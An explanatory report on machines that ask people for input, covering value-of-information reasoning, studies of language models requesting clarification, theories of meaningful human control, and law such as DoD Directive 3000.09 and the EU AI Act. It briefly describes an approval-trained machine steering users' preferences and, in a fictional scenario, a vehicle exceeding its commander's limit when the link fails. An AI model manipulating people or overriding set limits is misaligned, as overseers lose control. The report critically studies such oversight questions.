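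The argument has two weak points. First, in the standard game, people's preferences are fixed. If the machine's questions can change what people want, and its reward depends on their later preferences, it could gain by steering people towards goals that are easy to satisfy. Second, outside a simulation, nobody can look up a person's true reward, so developers have to train on something they can measure, such as ratings. This brings back some of the incentive to win approval. Developers can reduce that incentive by scoring results instead of answers, for instance whether the rover got through, and by fixing the wording of questions in advance, though the machine could still choose when to ask and which cases to ask about.

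### What trained systems do

These results all describe a machine that calculates correctly how to maximise a known objective. A language model is a program found by training, and nothing guarantees that it calculates the value of asking, even if the training reward was designed around that value.

An AI system can learn to ask by copying people, without having a reason of its own. In an early experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to imitate people who asked for clarification of vague questions and answered clear ones directly. No part of this training rewarded the model for finding out what the user wanted. How often it asked depended largely on the mix of examples. When the training data contained 12,311 examples of answering a clear question directly but only 611 different vague questions, the model failed to ask about 44.6% of vague questions.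 When the researchers cut the clear examples to 611, that rate fell to 7.1%, but the rate of needless requests for clarification rose from 1.2% to 12.2%.

Newer models don't follow the off-switch calculation closely either. In that calculation, the decision depends on *r*, the person's accuracy, but the models that You and colleagues tested barely responded to the expert's stated accuracy. They did respond to their own confidence, as the theory also predicts. Training on the choice itself improved their decisions, so a developer can strengthen the incentive, at least for costs like those used in training.

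Evidence on steering is thinner. Laidlaw and colleagues' point about RLHF is about what the method rewards, not how trained models word their questions. To test for steering directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on approval and one on results, and have both choose between neutral and leading versions of the same question. If the copy trained on approval chose the leading version more often, particularly for actions the operator should refuse, it would have learned to steer.

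## Does asking keep the machine under meaningful human control?

Even a machine that asks honest questions and follows the answers may leave its operator with little control. In the audit example, a fleet of rovers sent 500 queries and made 10,000 decisions without asking, so people took part in about one in twenty decisions. Whether that is enough depends on which decisions people took part in, what the operator knew, and what the operator could do without being asked. Theorists of meaningful human control disagree about how much each of these matters. Most write about weapons, but their accounts also apply to a rescue rover or a driverless car.

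### Information, judgement and accountability

Article 36, a British non-profit group that scrutinises new weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Its paper *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) starts from two premises. One is that people broadly reject the idea of a machine applying force with no human control at all. The other is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, doesn't provide that control. The paper then proposes four elements:

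- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings
- timely human judgement and action, with a chance to intervene in time
- accountability, both for the person in charge and for the wider system that produces the technology and the information.

A query helps most with information about the surroundings, because it can give the operator an up-to-date view when a choice arises. It is less useful for explaining how the technology works. If the rover checks the width of a gap but ignores the ceiling, the operator needs to know this beforehand, and a question about the gap won't reveal it. The operator also needs to be able to predict when the rover will ask. Otherwise, silence could mean that all is well or that the rover has missed something.

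Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, people have less control over a machine that works for longer or over a larger area, because more can change in ways they did not foresee. When the machine asks a question, it partly makes up for this by updating the operator. But Article 36 also warns against letting one human judgement cover more and more of what a machine does. It is concerned with the "attack", the unit of military action that the law of war expects a person to judge. Permissions for software can also come to cover more and more actions. A developer who approves all delete commands in advance, instead of one at a time, hasn't judged any of them individually.

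Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, apply the same elements to technology in general. They take transparency to mean that the user can question the system about its goals and reasoning, so the machine must answer questions as well as ask them. They also extend control from design and training, through use, to accountability afterwards. On this view, the engineers who choose the rover's threshold for asking exercise part of the control and should be accountable for it.

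Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, base their standard on existing weapons. They require that people make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether the action is lawful, and have effective control through testing and training. They give the example of a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, the person does not have meaningful control, even though a human fired it.

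Horowitz and Scharre also reject standards that nobody could meet. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) called for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers but is still in control, because he or she understands the weapon and the situation. By the same reasoning, a remote operator who sees only a camera frame can be in control if the frame and the operator's knowledge of the rover are enough to judge the question.

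The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account of meaningful human control in 2018, with two conditions. "Tracking" means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. "Tracing" means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. A machine could meet both conditions without asking anything, and asking doesn't guarantee that it meets either.

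Suppose the operator wants to decide whenever someone could get hurt, but the rover asks whenever it puts the chance of a clear passage between 54% and 89%. That rule responds to the expected delay, not to the operator's reason for wanting to be asked. The rover will ask about harmless passages but not about one it rates 95% clear, even if a person may be lying just inside. Tracking therefore has to cover both when the rover asks and what it does with the answer.

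### Levels of control

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapts a set of levels of control from research on how people supervise machines. *Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) gives a slightly modified version with five levels, which the table applies to the rover.

| Level | Who does what | The rover's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person chooses and starts each action | The operator picks the route and orders the rover to take it |
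| 2 | The program offers options and a person chooses | The rover lists the passage, the detour and turning back |
| 3 | The program chooses and a person must approve | The rover proposes the passage and waits for a "yes" |
| 4 | The program acts and a supervisor can override it | The rover enters the passage while the operator watches |
| 5 | The program acts on its original orders alone | The rover searches the building without further contact |

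A machine that asks is at level 2 or 3 while it waits for an answer and at level 4 or 5 the rest of the time. In the audit example, it is at level 4 or 5 for about 95% of decisions. A query can also appear to give the human more control than it does. The robot in *Plan or not* that took silence as consent was at level 4, although its list of options resembled level 2. Friday, the office agent with the five-minute limit, started at level 3 and ended at level 5.

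Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to set the level by rules agreed beforehand. They think accepting control at the planning stage in every case would be too permissive, because conditions can change after a machine sets off, but that one strict standard for all weapons would be too restrictive for some defensive systems. Their default is level 1 or 2, with exceptions that depend on what the system is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, level 4 might be acceptable for a system that only stops incoming rockets, while a system whose decisions come from machine learning should be closer to levels 1 and 2. A rescue service could write similar rules. The rover might need approval to enter any part of the building where people could be trapped, and only supervision elsewhere.

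These conditions don't include the machine's confidence, so a rover that was 99% sure might still have to ask. This conflicts with the value-of-information rule, under which the machine skips any question whose burden outweighs its expected benefit. Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to prevent malfunctions from causing unlawful harm, to make someone accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent decides about people's lives, bodies and property. The last aim can require a question even when the answer will almost certainly be "yes". People who value control only for its results will prefer the value-of-information rule, while those who think a person should make such decisions whatever the results will accept some delay and some questions that the rule would exclude.

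### The case for asking

People can't give careful thought to everything a machine does. In the audit example, operators spending 20 seconds on each decision would need 58 hours to judge all 10,500, but less than 3 hours to answer the 500 queries. If they had the full 58 hours, they could spend seven minutes on each query.

Supervising a machine that doesn't ask questions also works badly for people. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, write that it leaves a person with the dull and time-consuming job of acting as a failsafe. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, writes that operators' attention fades when a machine does very little for hours, and that they feel powerless to intervene when it acts faster than they can follow. They may also hold back when things are going wrong, to avoid blame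 for what happens next.

A machine that asks can involve people when there is something to decide. Alerts reduced people's workload in Jiang and colleagues' outdoor trial. This is evidence about attention, but it does not show whether the alerts came at the moments that mattered most for control.

### The machine chooses what people decide

The main objection is that the operator controls only the decisions the machine asks about. The rovers in the audit example asked on 400 of the roughly 600 occasions that called for a question, and the operator had no say in the rest. A machine with a faulty detector may be least likely to ask when it most needs to, so asking is a poor safeguard against malfunctions. The machine also chooses which options to present, so an operator who picks the detour over the passage may never learn about an open door behind the rover.

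People can decide in advance some of the situations in which a machine must ask. Suppose reviewers find that 60 of the 200 missed questions arose at stairwells, where the rovers made 300 of their 10,000 unassisted decisions. A rule that rovers must always ask at stairwells would add 300 queries and catch all 60. The rovers would then ask on 460 of the 600 occasions when they should, or 77% instead of 67%. But the other 240 new queries would be needless, which would cut the share of useful queries from 80% to 57.5%.

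A rule about when to ask works better if it depends on something software can check reliably. "Ask if someone may be under the rubble" depends on the same software that fails to notice people, while "ask before going down any stairs" depends on the rover's map and position, which are probably more reliable. Similarly, "ask before any risky command" depends on a coding agent recognizing the risk, whereas a separate program can enforce "ask before changing files outside this folder". People can also forbid an action outright, such as the rover pushing rubble, instead of requiring the machine to ask first.

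The operator could also look in without being asked and stop the rover if necessary, but random checks are much less efficient. Checking 5% of the unassisted decisions as they happen would take 500 checks, as many as there are queries, but would catch only about 10 of the 200 missed questions, even if the operator spotted every one among the decisions checked. The power to intervene also helps little if nobody has time to use it. Without a request, for example, a Waymo remote agent has no particular reason to look at a given car.

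Random checks of cases where the machine didn't ask are still necessary. They can reveal clusters of mistakes, such as the one in the stairwells, where people can then require the machine to ask. This answers much of the objection, but only for mistakes that have already happened or that someone has foreseen. Until reviewers find the next cluster, the machine's failures to ask still limit what people decide.

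### Control in name only

An operator who receives the right question may still be unable to judge it. Twenty seconds may be enough to see whether a gap is wider than the rover, but it is far too little to work out whether moving a beam could bring the ceiling down on someone. An operator who approves moving the beam after 20 seconds is close to the person Horowitz and Scharre describe, who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on.

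When designers can't give the operator more time, they can make the question easier to judge. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it happens. Prior control leaves time to think but relies on guesses about the situation, whereas real-time control uses current information but may leave too little time to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and using real-time control for late adjustments. Before the search, for instance, the operator and a structural engineer could agree that the rover must not touch anything that holds up the ceiling. During the search, the operator would only have to judge whether a particular beam does so, and could answer "can't tell".

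People also need time to take over. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control* gives the example of a car that suddenly hands full control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic. *Teaming up with information agents* (2021), which is about teams of people and machines that collect intelligence, puts a handover phase between automatic and manual work. It also assumes that a small part of the person's attention stays on the machine even when the machine is highly autonomous. An operator who answers questions from dozens of machines has little attention to spare for each one, so each query has to explain the situation from the beginning.

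A company could measure how much time pressure affects operators' answers by giving a sample of past queries to a second group of operators, with ten minutes for each query and all the footage. Even careful people sometimes disagree, so a third group should review the same queries under the same conditions as the second. If the quick answers differ from the slow ones in 25% of cases, but the two slow groups differ from each other in only 5%, the operators need more time or better evidence. The test can show whether the quick answers reflected the operators' considered judgement, but not whether that judgement was right.

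### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. Elish compares the nearest operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. An Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post raises a similar worry about armed robots, that leaving the decision to a human controller can make that person formally but not actually responsible.

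A machine that asks may make it more likely that the operator is blamed for errors, because each answer leaves a record that a person agreed. With 27 machines in the simple queue, an operator answers about 1,300 questions in an eight-hour shift. Someone who is right 90% of the time will get about 130 wrong. The designer knew this error rate and used it to decide that asking was worthwhile, so the errors are a predictable result of the design. Punishing the operator for one of them wouldn't change the rate. If approvals shifted blame from the company to its staff, punishment could also give the company a reason to have its machines ask more often.

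In the school-bus case in Austin, the car asked the remote agent two things in one question, and its software acted on a single "no", which was wrong. An inquiry that looked only at the agent's answer would miss the problems with the question and the software. Until someone explains the agent's mistake, nobody can tell how much better the agent could reasonably have done.

Moral responsibility for what an autonomous system does usually requires freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act on the decision. In Devitt's view, a soldier whose reduced role in a complex system has taken these away is not responsible, even if that soldier gave the final approval. Devitt also argues that a commander who gives in to automation bias has abandoned a duty to reason independently. These two judgements are hard to apply together, because a badly designed system can produce the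 bias. Investigators would need to ask, in fairness, whether a well-trained person with the same screen, workload and time would probably have made the same mistake.

If the screen, the workload or the time limit kept an operator from judging a request properly, the blame belongs mainly with whoever chose those conditions. Roff and Moyes want accountability to extend to the organisations that build and run a system, and Horowitz and Scharre hold each person responsible for their own part of a decision. Both approaches depend on good records. As well as the operator's answer, the log should show the picture they saw, how long they had, how many other queries were waiting and what would have happened if they hadn't replied.

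Spreading responsibility creates the opposite risk, that nobody answers for the harm. This "accountability gap" was one of the main reasons for demanding meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot missile battery's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 as an example. Naming in advance who is responsible for the operator's workload, the wording of questions and the machine's limits would reduce both risks.

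### Which decisions to hand over

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose that in teams of people and machines, only people should make moral decisions. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, including life, safety and privacy. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that people made earlier, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the target people launched it at. The distinction is less clear for an unmanned boat with orders to stop whatever it classifies as a threat, because the boat's software interprets the order.

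They describe several ways to divide the work, and use a surveillance drone as an example. Flying low gives it a better view but invades the privacy of any civilians below.

- A person can watch the drone's work and take over when civilians appear.
- A person can decide before the flight that the drone must not fly low over civilians.
- The drone can recognise that the situation involves a moral decision and leave that decision to a person.
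- The drone can weigh privacy against the search and decide for itself.

In the third arrangement, the machine asks. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this a light form of moral agency, because the machine uses moral reasoning only to recognise the problem. But recognising that a decision involves someone's values may be as hard as making it. Planners that almost never noticed when an instruction could refer to several objects might easily miss that a choice of altitude affects someone's privacy.

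The definition of a moral decision is also very broad. Every minute of delay can matter to a trapped person, so nearly every route the rover chooses affects a human value. If followed literally, the rule would send almost all of these choices to the operator and recreate the overload that asking is meant to avoid. People therefore have to settle most of these choices beforehand, for example by deciding how much risk of getting stuck the rover may accept to arrive sooner.

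In a related virtual-reality trial, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a town after an explosion, searching for victims with the help of unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several said that human control was important but shouldn't mean approving many of the robots' actions. Participants also said they felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The researchers responded by adding a requirement to limit communication, and suggested doing more through prior control. These remarks fit the case for selective questions, but the trial didn't test it, because the researchers deliberately left out robots that could recognise moral problems. The trial was also small, and how much control participants felt they had may differ from how much they actually had.

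### Advance control directives

Devitt develops prior control into a formal document, the "advance control directive". Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would set out what a machine may do while nobody can reach it or keep up with it. The directive would describe the machine, the conditions it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. Devitt's less controversial examples include rules for robots that go into tunnels to find trapped miners.

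Commanders would prepare by working through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. A simulation can slow down a machine that acts in milliseconds, or speed up one that drifts through the ocean for weeks, so that people can follow each decision. The directive would also cover inaction. Devitt asks whether an unmanned vessel on a secret mission should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat nearby. If nobody had anticipated this choice, the machine would not be set up to ask an operator about it.

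Devitt reports a warning from health care. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but there is a lot of evidence that they often aren't linked to the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and conversations beforehand rarely cover the situation that arises. Devitt replies that a machine can be restricted to a few well-understood functions, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. But a machine that sticks to the agreement doesn't help if circumstances change and the commander wants to change the directive but can't reach the machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection to control at the planning stage applies here too.

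Directives and questions can make up for each other's weaknesses. In Devitt's plan, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the conditions the directive was written for. If they differ and the link works, the machine could ask the operator instead of applying an old instruction to a new situation. If the link has failed, it can follow the directive's fallback. The rover's directive, for example, might allow it to enter any passage on the ground floor, but require it to ask if the floor has flooded and to leave the building if nobody answers.

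Medical practice also suggests how to judge whether a directive is valid. A patient's consent is valid only if the patient was able to decide and had adequate information, and it carries more weight after repeated conversations with experts than after one. Devitt argues that commanders who received only selected facts can't be fully responsible for what they signed. The same test could apply to a developer who lets a coding agent run commands overnight after reading a one-line description of "full access".

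### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose replacing the requirement for meaningful human control, which they define as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. They argue that such control defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine, slows decisions and needs a constant link that an enemy can attack. They add that it differs from how many armed forces assign responsibility. Under "mission command", a commander explains the mission's purpose, the result to achieve and the risks to accept, and subordinates decide how to carry out the mission. Devitt coined the phrase "meaningful human command" for control through directives, but Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command.

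They illustrate it with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital:

1. The vehicle offers three routes that trade speed against the risk of detection, and the commander chooses the middle one.
2. The commander orders it to report back if its exposure rises above normal limits, and to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the travel time.
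3. Dust makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down. This adds 2–3%, which is within its limits, and it only informs the commander.
4. A fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7%. The vehicle messages the commander for guidance.
5. The message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander learns of it partway through and approves.

For most of this scenario, the vehicle follows two triggers set by the commander. It acts without asking while it is within its limits, and asks when it reaches one. But it exceeds the limit when nobody can answer. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the detour served the mission's purpose. The commander, though, could not choose whether the vehicle took the detour, only whether it carried on. If the detour had led into an ambush, the vehicle's same reasoning would look like disobedience.

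The commander could have made this decision in advance by adding an instruction such as "If you can't reach me, you may add up to 10%." The vehicle would then have carried out the commander's decision instead of relaxing the commander's limit itself. The limit should also apply to the whole journey. If the vehicle compared each detour with the 5% limit separately, it could take three detours of 4% and add 12% without asking.

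The two camps are closer than the change of name suggests. Hepworth and colleagues criticise a strict kind of control, with constant observation and immediate intervention. But Roff and Moyes count design, training and accountability as parts of control, and Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall after launch. The camps disagree mainly about prediction. Article 36 treats predictability as the link between what a commander intends and what happens. Hepworth and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to predict a machine's actions in every situation, and aim to shape its decisions through constraints and preferences.

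They also argue that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the machine's use. An inquiry can use that chain to identify whom to question, but not to establish whether those people could have foreseen the outcome. If a commander can't predict when a vehicle will set aside an instruction to ask, the instruction gives much less control than it appears to. The story is invented, so it shows what its authors would accept but is not evidence that a real machine would judge the commander's intent correctly.

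### When asking adds to control

The following conditions are drawn from these arguments, and no single author proposes them as a set. Asking adds to human control to the extent that:

- People decide beforehand which decisions must come to them, and the rules rely where possible on things that the machine can measure reliably, such as its position, and not on its own sense of doubt.
- The operator has enough time and evidence for the particular question, can ask for more, and can say "can't tell" without the machine treating this as approval.
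- The operator's answer can change what the machine does. If the machine may overrule it, people have set the conditions for that in advance.
- People have chosen what the machine does when nobody replies, and it can't relax its limits because the link has failed.
- Someone has the time and authority to inspect the machine and stop it without waiting for a question.
- Reviewers sample the decisions that the machine made without asking, and can change the rules for asking when they find a pattern of missed questions.
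- Responsibility for a mistake extends to the people who set the operator's workload, designed the question and chose the machine's limits.

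## What do law and policy require of machines that ask?

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains one of the few official rules that require a machine to consult its operator. It covers weapons that find, select or attack targets with some autonomy. Such a weapon must complete an attack within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed machines or to cyber operations, so it covers neither the rescue rover nor a coding agent.

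### From "seek" to "obtain"

An earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required the weapon to end the engagement or "seek additional human operator input". Read literally, this wording could allow a weapon to send a query and continue without a reply. The 2023 text requires the weapon to obtain input, so it needs an answer. That text also drops the word "human", but this changes little because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

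The 2012 clause limited only time, while the 2023 clause also limits area. Suppose a commander orders an armed drone to attack a particular vehicle within 30 minutes and inside a certain valley, and the vehicle leaves the valley after 12 minutes. The 2012 clause doesn't require the drone to stop or ask, because it still has time left. The 2023 clause does, because the vehicle has left the permitted area. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, reviews the changes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) and concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

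Scharre also points out a change in the other direction. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons would behave this way, whereas now they have to "provide sufficient confidence". The new wording is more realistic, since no number of tests can rule out a rare failure, but somebody has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

Before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, three senior officials normally have to verify that its design meets the clause. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's general policy, which also contains the clause.

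The directive also gives developers a reason to build weapons that ask, because a semi-autonomous weapon does not need the senior review if it has no autonomous mode. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets and bring them to an operator's attention, but it may attack only those the operator has selected, so in effect it asks for permission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack.

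### When the link fails

The 2012 directive required designers to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 text has no specific rule for this. It mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure, and requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. According to the glossary, this means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

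The practical difference may be small. In 2012, a weapon that didn't comply with the rule needed senior approval. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to pick its own targets whenever the link failed would have an autonomous mode, which normally requires the same kind of approval. The clause on limits adds some protection, because a weapon that reaches a limit after losing its link can't obtain input and must end the engagement. But the clause doesn't require the weapon to contact anyone before it reaches a limit.

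Some defensive weapons can choose and attack targets while an operator supervises them. According to Scharre, the 2012 directive exempted these weapons from the senior review only if people were located with them and could, for example, shut them down by hand. The 2023 version drops that condition, so the supervisor may now be far away and able to stop the weapon only through the data link.

### What the clause leaves open

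The directive doesn't specify how much the operator must know before giving input. The weapon's controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand and must show the system's status, but they don't have to show what is around the target or how old the picture is. An operator who sees only "Time limit reached. Continue?" could arguably satisfy the clause by pressing "yes", which would hardly differ from Horowitz and Scharre's example of the light bulb and the button.

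The clause also doesn't limit how long the weapon may wait or how long an answer remains valid. A drone could circle for 20 minutes, receive a "yes" based on a picture from the start of the wait, and continue. The requirement to use weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war would still apply, but the clause itself would not require the drone to check whether the scene had changed.

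It is also unclear whether "input" means a considered judgement or a single press of a button. "Additional" suggests something new, so a general permission from before the launch probably wouldn't count. But a commander could set the limit at "30 minutes, or 40 if necessary", and the weapon then wouldn't have to ask at 30. The limits have to reflect the intentions of both the commander and the operator, but the clause requires input only from the operator and doesn't specify whether an operator may extend a limit that the commander set.

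Doubt about a target isn't an explicit trigger either. A weapon that can't determine whether a vehicle is a tank or an ambulance may still be within its time and area limits. The "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" could cover this case, if someone has written a suitable constraint. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation it detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive lets an operator approve a specific group of targets, but not a general class such as a model of tank. It doesn't make clear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one. The drones could ask, but the clause may not require it because they are still within their time and area limits.

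The directive's main standard doesn't settle these questions. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016, the United States told the United Nations that the right level depends on the circumstances. That is a reasonable argument for flexibility, but it makes it hard to show that a particular query gave the operator too little information.

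### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

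No revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans for a new military command that would start operating by October 2027, but didn't mention an updated directive. This is only weak evidence that the directive is unchanged, since the Pentagon could have revised it without publishing it. In April 2026 it approved new guidance on choosing targets without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest known version, and outsiders can't tell whether the clause on operator input will be kept.

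The case for speed concerns both how quickly the armed forces adopt AI and how quickly weapons act. The memorandum focuses mainly on adoption. It attributes delays to "undue bureaucracy" and argues that competitors are deploying autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. On the speed of weapons, the April guidance suggests that future warfare may be fast enough to require completely autonomous systems. It also describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them while people monitor.

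The argument about combat speed is the only one that counts directly against a requirement to ask. If missiles will arrive in seconds, a query may be useless. The 2023 directive already allows for this to some extent by exempting certain supervised defences against urgent attacks from senior review. The argument is much weaker for a drone that has searched for half an hour and run out of time, because a short wait for an answer may do little harm. Faster adoption doesn't require removing the clause, though testing whether a weapon obeys it takes time.

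The Pentagon's public position is more cautious than the April guidance. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, while the guidance covers what may come next. The memorandum itself requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a system could meet the requirement without ever asking anything.

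A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter from his office (2026) that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. Adversaries might also trigger such incidents on purpose to make host countries restrict American forces' access. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent this, particularly if it shortened testing. Testing matters a great deal for the clause on operator input, because a weapon that fails to detect that it has reached a limit will continue without asking.

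*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argues that the order "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the order makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for the use of AI. The armed forces would then largely judge for themselves whether their operators had enough information.

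They may not be able to do so. The directive relies on the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, but 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The figures come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts for this work by February.

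Congress may also set rules. A Senate committee put provisions on autonomous weapons into its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. The House committee's version would instead have the Pentagon update its own directive, considering many of the same issues but giving it more freedom over the details, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The association called the path to final passage uncertain. The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported in October that only the Senate's version included this command and that it might not reach the final law. At the end of November, the Pentagon was still planning for the possibility that Congress would not pass legislation for the Pentagon's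 own proposed command, according to Vincent.

### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively harmful effects. The United Nations wanted a binding agreement by 2026. The treaty's review conference in November 2026 set a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, which could be a binding protocol or a non-binding political declaration.

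The treaty's group of government experts works by consensus, so its agreed language tends to be general. Its 2019 guiding principles state that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. The principles also allow people and machines to interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life. This covers a query during an attack, but also a decision made at the design stage.

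In its 2023 report, the group agreed that control is needed to comply with the law of war. It said that, where necessary, countries should limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. Later drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the term many other countries prefer, "control".

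These limits resemble those in the US directive, but the 2023 report doesn't prescribe what a weapon must do when it reaches one. Countries could add the American clause to the new instrument, perhaps with a minimum standard for what the operator must see. Compliance with the clause would be hard to verify, though, because an inspector can't tell from the outside of a drone whether its software would wait for an answer.

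### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and essential infrastructure. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
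- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

These provisions require that people be able to intervene, but none of them requires the system to ask. Suppose a program ranks 1,000 job applicants and has low confidence in its ranking of 50 of them. Article 14 requires that a recruiter be able to overrule any of the results, but it does not require the program to flag those 50. A company could still have the program ask the recruiter about them as an oversight measure, because the article lets such measures vary with the system's risks and autonomy.

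A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for some police and border work. This check resembles a request for approval, but the duty falls on the organisation using the system, not the machine. As with the rover's two operators, one misleading picture could fool both reviewers.

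Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In July, the EU postponed this to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. The act excludes purely military systems. Cars come under separate EU vehicle rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

### Remote assistance on the road

Germany has one of the most specific laws on machines that ask. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has allowed cars without a driver in approved areas if a person called the "technical supervisor" is available at a distance. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously. The act requires the car's equipment to handle the following sequence:

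1. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it stops in the safest place it can find.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre.
4. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car refuses it and remains in a safe state.

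The car must also signal the need for a decision early enough for the supervisor to respond. If the radio link breaks, the car must stop safely. The supervisor can deactivate it at any time.

This sequence settles several questions that the US directive leaves open. The operator must receive relevant data, the car has a set fallback, and the law defines when the car may reject an answer. The law also sets when the car must ask, rather than leaving that to the car's own level of doubt. But if the software fails to detect a solid line, the car crosses it without asking. The sequence also covers only requests for permission, not questions of fact such as whether a school bus has its signals on, which a Waymo car asked in Austin. The duty to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre might still help in such a case if the car's own sensors could detect the danger.

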